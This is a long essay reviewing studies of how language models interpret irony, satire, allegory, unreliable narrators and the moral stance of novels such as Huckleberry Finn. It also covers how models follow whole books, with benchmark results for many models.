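Language models at first handled irony less well than metaphor. The models that Hu and colleagues tested in 2022 did worst on irony, humour and remarks that deliberately break Grice's rules. Similarly, Yakura (2024) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool* that larger models understood metaphor better than smaller ones but were no better at sarcasm.

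By late 2026 the best models had largely closed this gap on multiple-choice questions. Besides the short questions, Cao and colleagues used 20 ironic exchanges from each of two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. They changed the characters' names and shortened the background but kept the lines. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions.

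| Questions | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short metaphors, English | 98% | 90% | 78% | not tested |
| Short ironic remarks, English | 97% | 80% | 65% | not tested |
| Television irony, English | 95% | 85% | 48% | 85% |
| Television irony, Chinese | 95% | 78% | 35% | 90% |

Gemini did better than the native speakers in both languages, but with 20 exchanges and ten people, the difference is only a rough estimate. The scripts may also have been in its training data. That would have helped only a little, because scripts rarely explain their irony and Cao and colleagues wrote the answers themselves.

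Each question had one wrong answer that took the remark literally, and the weaker models often chose it. On the Chinese television irony, it made up 76% of the eight models' wrong answers, against 15% of the native speakers'. In English the difference was small, 54% against 45%. People who miss a joke often still see that it is a joke but misjudge its point. The models more often took the remark at face value, like a reader who thinks Swift was seriously recommending cannibalism in "A Modest Proposal".

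Asking models to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering reduced the share of literal mistakes, while simply asking them to reason step by step increased that share slightly. Neither instruction helped Gemini, whose overall scores fell a little.

A multiple-choice test also assumes there is a right answer. For *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) collected 300 scenes involving sarcasm, passive aggression and the like, and found that their human annotators often disagreed about them. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 depending on the type of remark, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Chun and colleagues take this as a sign that several readings can be valid.

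Models sometimes settle on one reading too quickly. In an exchange from Foster and colleagues' LALA test, someone says they have a lot of backstory to explain, and the other person replies, "Drop the lore man." The reply could be slang for "tell me everything" or a request to leave the backstory out. The expert who wrote the question wanted both readings. DeepSeek R1 confidently interpreted the listener as impatient, while Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently interpreted the listener as friendly and curious.

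### Explaining satire

To understand satire, a reader has to spot the reversed attitude and also know what is being satirized. Gupta and colleagues collected 500 articles from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical news site, and 500 from its American counterpart, The Onion. They told the models that the articles were satirical, let them search the web, and asked what each article satirized and how. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers from 1 to 5.

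Four small models with seven or eight billion parameters did badly. On the Australian articles, they averaged about 2 for identifying the target and often reported the invented people and events as real. On 100 of the same articles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.48 for the target and 4.98 for the explanation, mostly without searching.

Working through the four steps about the narrator and implied author helped the small models considerably. Llama 3.1 8B's explanations of the Australian articles rose from 2.83 to 3.57. But a prompt with the same steps but without the literary terms helped at least as much, so the benefit came mainly from dividing the task into steps. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no room to improve.

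These near-perfect scores should be treated with some caution. Three people checked 50 of the grades, all for answers by Llama and none for answers by GPT-5.6 Sol. Their average scores for explanations rose and fell with Gemini's, but they didn't agree well with one another. Graders can also give high marks to a wrong explanation because it is confident and has the expected form. In the LALA test, a man in a bright shirt gives a woman a gardener's phone number, she asks where he got "this number", and he says a vintage shop. He is pretending she meant his shirt, since a striking piece of clothing can be called a number. GPT-OSS 120B explained the joke with a vinyl record and a song about a gardener, neither of which was in the story. A small Qwen model acting as grader gave it full marks for explaining a double meaning.

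### Stories about real events

An allegory can run for pages without a single sentence that sounds odd, so a reader may never suspect a second story. Ahuja and colleagues tested whether models would find that second story. So that no critic could have already explained the texts, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new allegories about 27 historical events, including the Great Depression, the Spanish Civil War and the Apollo program. Twelve of the events were from South Asia.

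The model first read the Wikipedia article on the event and listed the main people, incidents and themes. It then turned these into science fiction or fantasy, including some clues but not naming the event or anyone involved. It wrote ten stories for each event, 270 in all.

In one fantasy, a matriarch called Elara rules the realm of Eldoria. The story stands for the Emergency in India, the period from 1975 to 1977 when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled by decree. A reader who knows the history can match the two step by step:

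| In the story | In India |
|---|---|
| A scholar shows that Elara's reign rests on a flawed ritual, and an assembly agrees | A court rules that Gandhi's election was invalid |
| An oracle echoes her words, and a "Protective Veil" falls over the realm | The president declares an emergency at her request |
| Shadows carry off an elder who called for "Total Harmony" | Police arrest Jayaprakash Narayan, who had called for "Total Revolution" |
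| Her son, who has no title, forces "Soul-Binding" on people and razes old districts | Her son Sanjay, who held no office, promotes mass sterilization and slum clearance |
| She calls a conclave, confident of support, and loses power | She calls an election and loses |

Any one of these details would fit several countries, since many rulers have invented a threat and many have had an ambitious son. The combination fits only one country, so a reader has to consider several resemblances together to recognize the event.

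Six models then read the stories in one of three roles. The "critic" prompt told the model that it was a famous New York Times critic and asked for an in-depth analysis. The "deep reader" prompt asked for the model's in-depth thoughts on the story. Only the "historian" prompt directed the model to look for history. It told the model that it was a Harvard historian and asked whether the author was alluding to a historical event.

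The researchers also varied what else the model knew. In some cases they gave the author a name typical of the country where the event took place. In others they gave the name to the model itself, as the reader. These are the percentages of stories for which three of the models named the right event:

| Role | Extra information | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | none | 61.5 | 25.6 | 44.8 |
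| Critic | author's name | 70.0 | 34.1 | 49.1 |
| Critic | reader's name | 65.9 | 28.9 | 50.6 |
| Deep reader | none | 44.8 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Deep reader | author's name | 57.4 | 31.9 | 51.3 |
| Deep reader | reader's name | 61.1 | 29.3 | 54.3 |
| Historian | none | 93.0 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Historian | author's name | 95.6 | 72.2 | 69.3 |
| Historian | reader's name | 95.2 | 73.0 | 69.6 |

The role made the biggest difference. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 26% to 73% came from being asked about history, and the name added only the last ten points. GPT-5 named the event in 61.5% of the stories when given the role of a critic and in 93% when given the role of a historian.

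Including the author's name usually helped, though not for every model. An Indian author's name on a story about Eldoria is a reason to think of Indian history, and human readers often use such hints. Even small changes in the prompt's wording affected GPT-5's performance. It did much better when asked to respond as a famous critic than as an ordinary reader, although neither prompt mentioned history.

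The results held up when GPT-5 wrote the allegories instead. It wrote only 54, and it named the event in 68.5% of them as a critic and 96.3% as a historian, again without a name.

These allegories are much easier to decode than Orwell's. Ahuja and colleagues say that the stories aren't subtle, and in the one about the Great Depression, panicking citizens rush to withdraw their savings of energy from failing "Data Banks". A model wrote the stories, and AI fiction is generally explicit, so other models may have found them easier to decode than an allegory written by a person. No people took the test, so we can't say whether 61.5% would be a good or bad score for a critic. Newer models have also replaced all six that were tested, and they may detect more.

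The scoring also gives no credit to a critic who reads the Eldoria story as being about rulers who exploit fear but doesn't name the Emergency, even though that critic has understood much of the story. Because every story was based on a historical event, the experiment can't show how often a model in the historian's role would find an event in a story that has none. Such false positives are a real risk when the question is worded to encourage a yes.

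### Hinting without giving the answer away

Ahuja and colleagues also tested models as writers, using the picture game based on Dixit, in which only some of the players should understand a clue. Over 100 games, the seven models gave clues that were too obvious 52% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, and too obscure at most 8% of the time. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model, gave the fewest obvious clues.

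Experience helped some models. In a separate set of three-player games, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of obvious clues fell from 92% to 76% when it could remember the previous three rounds, while GPT-5's share hardly changed.

In the games where two players shared a set of stories, 93% of GPT-5's clues referred to the stories when it knew who its partner was, but only 20% did when it didn't know that another player had them too. Gemini 2.5 Pro still used them in 83% of its clues, but in its written reasoning it almost never considered that someone else might know them. It seems to have used the stories because they were in its prompt, not because it had worked out who would understand the references.

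In a second game, based on Wavelength, teammates again shared some stories. A player sees a point on a scale, such as one from "ephemeral" to "permanent", and gives a clue that should lead a teammate to the point but mislead the other team. The models succeeded about a third of the time. A clue that both teams understood equally well would put the player's own team ahead no more than about half the time, so the result is little sign that the models' clues helped their teammates more than their opponents.

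### Finding and noticing

In the allegory test, GPT-5 nearly always identified the hidden event when told to look for one. Without that instruction, it omitted the event from more than half of the analyses it wrote as a deep reader. A high score for finding a hidden meaning on request is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice one unprompted.

Most tests of figurative language measure whether a model can find a figurative meaning, but not whether it notices unprompted that there is one. A multiple-choice question about irony lists the ironic reading among the answers, so the model only has to recognize it. Gupta and colleagues told their models that the articles were satire. The test with Serbian metaphors came closer to measuring whether models notice, since the prompt didn't call them metaphors, but anyone asked to interpret "Love is radiance" will guess that it isn't meant literally.

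Without such help, all 17 models scored zero on a LALA question in which Foster and colleagues gave them Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot. A good answer would explain how the new style changes the speech and makes it a parody. The models included Claude Fable 5, which came first in the test as a whole with 72.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice.

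This is a single question, and caution about suicide is reasonable in an assistant that talks to the public. The result is still striking because the same model explained satirical articles almost perfectly when it knew they were satire, but responded to a parody of one of the most famous speeches in English drama as though it were sincere.

Anyone using a model to draw values from books can partly avoid this problem by having it consider, for every text, whether the author might mean the opposite of what the narrator says. But a model that looks for irony everywhere may also find it in sincere writing and reverse values the author held. A useful test would be to mix satires like Swift's with sincere pamphlets in the same style, including some whose proposals modern readers find nearly as shocking, and ask the model only what each author wanted people to do.

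## What a story shows and what it approves

Swift's narrator makes a proposal, so readers who recognize the irony know at least what Swift was attacking. Most novels show people lying, stealing, marrying and making sacrifices without proposing anything, and their authors seldom state which of these actions they approve of.

Anyone who wants to learn values from a scene therefore has to keep four things apart:

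- what a character does
- what the narrator thinks of it
- what the story as a whole suggests about it, which is the story's stance
- what readers believe about it

The four usually agree in a simple fable, so it hardly matters which one a machine learns, but in a novel they can all differ.

### The narrator and the implied author

The terms that Gupta and colleagues applied to satire come from Wayne Booth's *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). Booth called a narrator who speaks or acts in line with the work's norms reliable, and any other narrator unreliable. Those norms are the values of the implied author, the author a reader imagines from everything in the book, including its events, ending and choice of narrator. Booth thought that unreliable narrators are more often mistaken than lying.

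A narrator can be unreliable in one way and not in another. According to *Unreliability*, an entry in a University of Hamburg online handbook, the theorist James Phelan distinguishes between reporting events, interpreting them and evaluating them. Narrators very often get the events right and the evaluation wrong. In Ambrose Bierce's "Oil of Dog", the narrator recalls helping his mother throw babies into a river, but he calls her "honest" and supposes that nature provided the river for the purpose. A reader who checked only his facts would not notice that he is unreliable.

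The implied author can also differ from the real one. The University of Hamburg's *Implied Author* (2013) gives the example of Tolstoy, who in old age was much less convinced of many of his ideas than his late works suggest. As a journalist, Dostoevsky attacked ideologies that he treated with remarkable understanding in his novels. So a machine can't simply look up a novel's stance in its author's letters or journalism.

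Critics of the implied author object that readers construct it for themselves, and that neither Booth nor his followers have shown how to identify it in a given book. This makes it difficult to grade a machine's answers about a novel's stance. But readers do cite evidence from the text when they argue about that stance, and the evidence supports some readings better than others.

### Huckleberry Finn's letter

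By chapter 31 of Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a boy of thirteen or fourteen, has travelled a long way down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Two swindlers who joined them have sold Jim out for forty dollars, and a farmer is holding him for the reward. Huck narrates the book. He believes, as people in slaveholding Missouri have taught him, that Jim belongs to Miss Watson and that helping him escape is stealing from her.

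Huck concludes that God has caught him in this theft. He tries to pray but can't, because he knows he still means to help Jim. He then writes to Miss Watson to tell her where Jim is, and at once feels "washed clean of sin". Before sending the letter, he thinks back over the journey and remembers Jim standing watch in his place so Huck could go on sleeping, and how glad Jim was when Huck came back out of the fog. Then he notices the letter, says "All right, then, I'll go to hell", and tears it up.

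A system could learn something different at each of the four levels:

| Level | In the chapter | What a system would learn |
|---|---|---|
| What Huck does | He tears up the letter and sets off to free Jim, lying to people on the way | Help a friend escape, and lie when it is useful |
| What Huck thinks as narrator | Helping Jim is a sin that leads to hell | Return people who escape from slavery to their owners |
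| The story's stance | Huck does right while believing that he is doing wrong | A person's decency can be a better guide than the morality they grew up with |
| What readers believe | Readers today condemn slavery, but a slaveholder of the 1840s would have sided with Huck's conscience | Whatever the readers it consults already believe |

A system that copied Huck's conduct would learn to free Jim, the most important decision to get right. But it would learn to deceive strangers with equal confidence, because it couldn't distinguish the parts of his conduct that mattered. Quixote also learned from conduct, since it rewarded an agent for performing the events of a story.

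A system that trusted the narrator would do much worse. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake with the man who said he wanted a small, normal life. Here the same mistake would lead a system to treat one of the best-known novels about the wrongs of slavery as evidence in favour of slavery.

### How readers find the stance

Huck never argues that slavery is wrong. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) makes this point about chapter 16, where Huck sets out to betray Jim and then lies to two slave hunters to protect him. Every reason Huck considers favors betraying Jim. He tells himself that Miss Watson never did him any harm, and neither did the man who owns Jim's children. Only his feelings pull him the other way. Jim calls Huck the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. A program that collected and weighed the arguments in the chapter would find arguments for slavery and none against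 it.

Twain's choice of details is evidence of his stance. In chapter 31, Huck tries to remember something that would harden him against Jim, but remembers only kindness. Twain invented those memories and could just as easily have given Huck a grievance. He also had Huck feel cleansed by writing a letter that would return his friend to slavery. A reader can ask why Twain chose these details, just as a reader of the mountain story asks why the narrator mentions the cold. The best explanation is that Twain wanted readers to see that Huck's conscience was wrong.

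That answer comes easily only to readers who already believe that Jim's freedom matters more than Miss Watson's property. The handbook entry on unreliability quotes a similar point from the critic Ansgar Nünning, who wrote that a pederast would find nothing wrong with *Lolita*, Vladimir Nabokov's novel about a man who abuses a young girl. So a reader must already have some values to find the values in a novel. Language models have some because they have trained on abolitionist speeches, histories of slavery and a great deal of commentary on *Huckleberry Finn*.

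Twain opened *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with a notice threatening to banish anyone who tried to find a moral in it. Eleven years later, he offered one himself in an introduction he drafted for public readings of the chapter 16 scene. The Mark Twain Project's *Explanatory Notes* quote his proposal that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience".

Even with the author's help, readers disagree about the lesson. Bennett thought people should use their sympathies to check their principles. He didn't think sympathy should always win, since a mother who can't bear her sick child's screams might keep the doctor away.

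Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that this reading ignores the last part of the book, in which Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer set out to free Jim from a cabin. They could do it easily, but Tom wants an adventure like the ones in novels, so they keep Jim there for three weeks, fill the cabin with rats and snakes, and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which damages his teeth. Huck shows no concern about any of this. He also never doubts that slavery is acceptable. When Jim gives up his chance of escape to wait for a doctor for Tom, Huck explains this by saying that Jim must be "white inside".

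Clarke therefore thinks sympathy is an unreliable check on a bad morality, because the morality shapes the sympathy. In chapter 16, for instance, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children and not for the children. Clarke concludes from the novel that people have to think consciously about right and wrong to get free of bad assumptions. A critic in the American literary journal VQR similarly called the letter scene "as much a defeat as a victory", because Huck still believes slavery is right.

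These readers all agree that the novel doesn't share Huck's view of slavery, but they disagree about what general advice to draw from it. A system that recorded the novel's stance should be far more confident that the novel doesn't share Huck's view than about any general advice.

### Detecting unreliable narrators

A system that could recognize unreliable narrators could at least identify text that shouldn't be trusted. To test whether language models can do this, Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) collected 817 short first-person texts for *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*. They took 499 from old fiction and the rest from blogs, Reddit and hotel reviews. Ten people trained in English literature labeled the texts for three kinds of unreliability, with at least two people per text. Their agreement was good, between 0.71 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1.

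The researchers then gave the same questions to six models and scored the answers with an F1 measure, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. In this version, rare answers count as much as common ones. Random guessing would score at most about 100 divided by the number of possible answers.

| Sign of unreliability | Possible answers | Most that guessing would score | Best model's score |
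|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics, such as "I think" or "it's hard to remember" | 2 | 50 | 64 |
| Another character's contradiction, or a narrator who was unreliable in the past and hasn't changed | 3 | 33 | 36 |
| Resemblance to a stock type: naive observer, madman, rogue or clown | 5 | 20 | 31 |

These results are poor, but they come from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Medium, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. Several of these models were small even by 2025 standards, and developers have since replaced all six with much stronger ones.

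More importantly for anyone interested in values, these labels don't measure what Booth was describing. A witness who admits that her memory is poor is labeled unreliable because the admission counts as a verbal tic, though Booth might well have considered her honest and sensible. Huck, who has no doubt that he is sinning, would probably be labeled a naive observer, but a machine couldn't learn from that label alone which of his opinions to reject. The texts were also very short. The fiction excerpts averaged 194 tokens, and a reader can't compare a narrator with the norms of a whole work after reading a paragraph or two.

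A better test would use complete stories and ask where the narrator's judgment differs from the judgment the story supports, and what in the text shows the difference. Human readers might find it harder to agree on these answers than on verbal tics.

### Readers who disagree about a moral judgment

*Interpretation modeling* (Allein, Truşcă and Moens, 2023) found very little agreement among people asked what moral judgment a sentence implied. The sentences came from posts on a Reddit forum where people defend their opinions and invite others to change their minds. From 6,820 sentences, paid readers picked 2,018 that seemed to imply something about a person's character.

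At least five other readers then saw each of those sentences along with the title of the post. They wrote what the sentence meant in their own words and rated their attitude to its author. For each person the sentence mentioned, they named any character trait the author was implying and marked it as good or bad. They also placed the trait in a scheme based on Aristotle, in which a virtue lies between two faults, as courage does between cowardice and rashness.

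The researchers had chosen the sentences because they seemed to contain a judgment, but all the readers of a sentence agreed that it did in only 291 cases, or 14%. Agreement about whether an implied trait was good or bad was 0.354 on a scale like the one above. One sentence criticized South Africa's governing party, the ANC, for making Marxist policies a priority. One reader thought its author supported apartheid, while another saw only a remark about the importance of social and economic policy.

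Some of this disagreement must come from reading sentences in isolation. A novel gives readers far more context, and readers of *Huckleberry Finn* agree at least about slavery. But a novel's judgments can be less direct than those of someone arguing on Reddit, and a longer text gives readers more to disagree about.

Allein and colleagues also trained two small models, GPT-2 and T5, to write the different readings. They gave the models each reader's attitude to the author and the traits that reader had found. T5 did better than GPT-2 on most measures, and both generally did better when writing one reader's interpretation at a time than several together. Because the models were given the moral judgments and only had to put them into words, the experiment is better evidence of how much readers vary than of whether a model can make such judgments itself.

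If readers disagree this much, a training set that gives each passage a single correct moral label will often record only one person's opinion, or the majority's. Keeping every reader's answer would let a system learn which judgments are widely shared and which are disputed.

### Does literature carry human values?

The argument against learning values from literature starts by granting that literature carries them. Philosophers have disputed this for a long time. In Plato's *Republic*, from about 375 BC, Socrates wants to keep some of the most famous Greek stories away from children, including Hesiod's tale of the god Cronus castrating his father. A child, he says, can't tell which stories have a hidden meaning, and what children absorb early is hard to remove. He also complains that poets show unjust people living happily. By the end of the dialogue, the only poetry he would let into his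 ideal city is hymns to the gods and praise of good people. (Whether Plato agreed with everything he had Socrates say is another question about stance.)

Riedl's team similarly gave an agent stories about buying medicine that never mentioned stealing it. Choosing stories this way can pass on values somebody has already chosen, but it can't reveal what people value.

Socrates was right that stories are full of bad behaviour. Writers need conflict, and characters who break their promises create it. But a story about breaking a norm usually also contains evidence of the norm. Characters hide what they have done, make excuses, or fear what the neighbours will say. Huck's shame accurately reflects what white Missourians expected of him. A machine could learn a lot about the norms of the time from it, provided it didn't mistake those norms for the novel's own.

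The age of most literature is a more serious problem. Better interpretation can correct for a narrator's prejudices, but not for the author's. Phelan, in *Reliable, Unreliable, and Deficient Narration*, distinguishes unreliable narration, which is intentional, from deficient narration, which is not. If a narrator expresses a prejudice that the author shares, the book may contain no sign that it is wrong, and a machine that read the book perfectly would then learn the prejudice.

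Readers disagree about whether Twain meant to condemn the boys' treatment of Jim at the end of *Huckleberry Finn*. Clarke favours a reading in which it stands for the abuse that Black Americans still suffered in the twenty years after the Civil War, though they were free in law. On that reading, Twain meant readers to be appalled. Others think he was playing Jim's suffering for laughs. In the early 1960s Paul Moses, a Black colleague of Booth's at the University of Chicago, objected to teaching the novel because of how it portrayed Jim. Booth opened a later book on the ethics of fiction with this episode. The reviewer Eugene Goodheart saw Moses's objection as an early sign of the revolts later that decade.

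Published fiction also leaves out most of the people who have ever lived. Missouri made it a crime in 1847 to teach Black people to read and write, so few people in Jim's position could have written a novel about it, and more training data won't recover testimony they were unable to write down. Readers know Jim through Twain, a white author writing as a white boy. Percival Everett's novel *James* (2024) retells the story with Jim as narrator, and its Jim reads philosophy and speaks in dialect only when white people are listening. It is a fine reply to Twain, but Everett wrote it 140 years later and had to imagine what Jim thought.

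Another objection is that novelists may explore a view without endorsing it, as Dostoevsky did. Booth's answer was that authors can't avoid conveying values. Literariness' *Wayne C Booth and the Rhetoric of Fiction* (2019) summarizes his conclusion that all of a writer's choices are rhetorical, even the dialogue and the setting. That seems right, since even a neutral tone affects how readers judge a murder. But some novels convey two sets of values at once. The handbook entry on the implied author describes *The Brothers Karamazov* as both a defence of God and a hidden criticism of him. The correct answer to a question about that novel's stance may be that it doesn't have a single one.

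Riedl was hopeful because protagonists often embody what their culture admires. Huck is loyal, brave and quick-witted, and generations of readers have loved him for it. But he is also wrong about slavery from beginning to end. A machine would still have to distinguish the qualities readers are supposed to admire from the ones they are supposed to recognize as flaws.

In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a stronger case for literature. She argued that only a narrative can properly state some truths about how to live, because good judgment depends on noticing details that general rules leave out. Huck, for example, knows a rule about property, but he changes his mind about turning Jim in when he remembers particular nights on the raft. On this view, a machine could use novels more to practice noticing which details matter than to learn a list of approved conduct.

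In 1997, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner responded to arguments like hers by saying that reading great literature doesn't make people better, as the conduct of many highly cultured people shows. This is a fair objection to the claim that novels improve their readers. It has less force against the narrower claim that novels contain moral knowledge, because a reader can understand a value without acting on it, and so could a machine.

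Disagreement between stories can also be useful, as long as the system keeps track of who wrote what, and when. Booth thought readers should judge a story by comparing their experience of it with other people's, a process he called coduction. The University of Waterloo's *Works by and about Booth* quotes his view that every such judgment invites further conversation. A system could imitate part of this process by comparing many stories, and many readings of each.

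But comparing stories doesn't by itself show which is right. After Harriet Beecher Stowe attacked slavery in *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), other American writers published more than twenty novels defending it, including Mary Eastman's *Aunt Phillis's Cabin* in the same year. A machine that read all of them would get a detailed record of what Americans disagreed about. The proslavery novels outnumbered Stowe's, though hers sold more copies than they did, and neither count is a reason to think slavery right or wrong.

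## Following a whole novel

Huck tears up his letter in chapter 31 because he remembers nights on the raft that Twain described many chapters earlier. Someone who read only that chapter would see that Huck is fond of Jim, but not that he had nearly betrayed Jim once before. Most of the tests described so far used a remark, a paragraph or a short story. Length made no clear difference to how well GPT-4 and Claude summarized the Columbia team's stories, but many novels are more than ten times as long as the longest of them.

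Besides being long, a novel is hard to follow because readers have to connect chapters that are far apart. In chapter 16 of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), Wickham tells Elizabeth Bennet, whom he hardly knows, how badly Mr Darcy has treated him. She finds him charming and believes him. Some twenty chapters later, a letter from Darcy gives her the other side, and she sees how odd it was of Wickham to confide such things to a stranger. The letter makes the earlier scene evidence against Wickham. It also changes Elizabeth, who is ashamed of having judged both men so fast. Austen spreads the novel's view of marrying for money over several couples, so no single chapter contains it. Charlotte Lucas, for example, accepts a man she doesn't respect because she needs a home.

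### Finding a passage and combining many

A reader needs only one page to answer some questions about a novel, such as where Darcy first proposes to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*. To judge whether she was right to refuse him, the reader has to combine what Wickham told her, what Darcy did to her sister, how he proposed, and what she learned the next day.

Early tests on long texts measured only whether a model could find a piece of information. In the best-known kind, called a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers insert an unrelated sentence into a long document and ask the model to retrieve it. A version of GPT-4 Turbo found the sentence every time in documents of 128,000 tokens.

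*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder task called NoCha. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, with one true and one false claim in each pair, differing in a single detail. Of the novels, 63 were from 2023 or 2024, so that models were unlikely to have seen them or any commentary on them. Each model received a whole book and one claim at a time, and got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

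One pair of claims on NoCha's website concerns the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*, in which an expert called Nusis studies a "reagents key" from a wooden chest. The true claim is that she can't work out what kind of portal it opens, and the false one is that she can. She fails because the object is actually the cure for a poison. One model rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key hadn't come from the chest. It also rejected the false claim, but without objecting to the same detail. If the claims had been marked separately, the model would have got credit for one correct answer without having followed the book.

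GPT-4o did best, getting 55.8% of pairs right. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, while every model with downloadable weights did worse than guessing. GPT-4 Turbo, which does well on needle-in-a-haystack tests, scored 40.2%. Other people who had read the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels (97.4%) on single claims, compared with about 77% of single claims that GPT-4o judged correctly.

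For 121 of the pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book was needed to settle each one. The table shows how models did with the whole book, and how GPT-4o did with only the excerpts that a keyword search ranked most relevant.

| Evidence needed | Pairs | Commercial models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 25 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
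| A longer passage | 48 | 47.6% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 58 | 41.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

Search worked best when one or two sentences provided enough evidence, but there were only 15 such pairs, so each one changes the score by nearly seven percentage points. It worked less well when the evidence was spread across the book, partly because GPT-4o received the excerpts out of order. A search can also miss a passage whose importance depends on the rest of the story. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) reports that, on Chinese questions about detective stories, a search program found 59.5% of the relevant material when it also had information about the whole book, compared with 51.1% without it.

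One mistake that Karpinska and colleagues describe is more instructive than the scores. In a mystery by Benjamin Stevenson, a publisher called Wyatt apologizes to the narrator, Ernest, who doesn't know why. Wyatt believes that one of his authors, McTavish, has given Ernest a bad review. GPT-4o rejected a claim that this was the reason for the apology, citing the later revelation that Ernest's agent was behind the review. The model judged Wyatt's motive by what the novel reveals later instead of by what he believed when he apologized.

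In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, a ghost called Clover plays music to cheer up her granddaughter and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim that called Clover benevolent, with the explanation that she was helpful but the book never explicitly says she is entirely benevolent. This is the more worrying mistake for value learning, because novelists mostly show what people are like gradually, through their actions.

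The models also did worse on speculative fiction (38.8%) than on historical fiction (56.4%), perhaps because general knowledge helps less in an invented world. They sometimes answered correctly despite misreading the book. Among the answers the researchers checked, the explanation was wrong for 17% of Claude 3 Opus's correct labels and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

By February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview led NoCha with 67.4%, according to *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025). That score, too, is now too old to be a guide to the models of late 2026. Pham and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to small models, using claims that Claude wrote from chapter outlines. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. They thought this was probably because human readers write claims about details that an outline leaves out. The benefit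 was mostly limited to generated material, much as it was for the small models that learned from generated stories.

### Newer models and longer books

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,124 questions about 103 complete novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens. A language model wrote the questions using plot summaries from online encyclopedias, which the models being tested didn't get. Because many of the books are well known, Du and colleagues discarded every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. This filter removed most of the questions cut from the original 11,584.

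They compared three ways of answering. In the first, a search picked three short passages. In the second, the model ran up to eight searches of its own. In the third, it read the whole novel.

| Model | Three passages | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

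Three of these four models did clearly better when they read the whole novel than when they searched it. Claude Opus 4 did best with repeated searches, at 64.8%, but most of the novels were too long for it to read whole. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found 95 fully correct, so even a perfect reader would lose some marks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on very long novels as on shorter ones, while the other three models got worse. The Decoder reported a similar result for Fiction.liveBench, which Epoch AI describes as 36 questions about 30 stories, requiring inference and an understanding of chronology. OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 128,000 tokens, but its performance fell sharply at 192,000, while Gemini's held steady.

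All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *LongNovel* (2026) tests some newer ones, though on texts of up to about 100,000 tokens, which are not always whole books. The model reads the text and a summary of it, then judges whether the summary contains errors, such as a false cause or a wrong relationship between characters. Half the summaries contain errors, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
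|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67% |

There were only 100 summaries for the longest texts, so DeepSeek's true figure could be anywhere from about 75% to 90%. Still, its results show no sign of the decline with length seen in nearly every model a year or two earlier. That decline has shrunk, and in some models it has disappeared at the lengths tested.

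Some failures have little to do with length, since DeepSeek misjudged one summary in five even on the shortest texts. *LongNovel* identifies one cause, which is that models don't always match a general statement in a summary to the series of particular actions it describes in the book. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had this trouble with the kindly ghost.

Both tests are also about what happened in a book. Du and colleagues removed criticism and interpretation from the encyclopedia pages before generating questions, so that every question would have a definite answer. That makes sense for a reading test, but it means even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence that a model can recognize a novel's stance.

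### Which chapters a summary covers

Anyone who summarizes a novel has to decide which parts matter. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models make this decision. They took Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 out-of-copyright novels and had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarize the same books. They then traced each sentence of every summary to the chapters it described.

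A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, did the tracing one chapter at a time. Its F1 score was 80 out of 100 on four novels that two experts had also matched by hand. Individual matches are therefore often wrong, but averages over 150 books should be fairly reliable.

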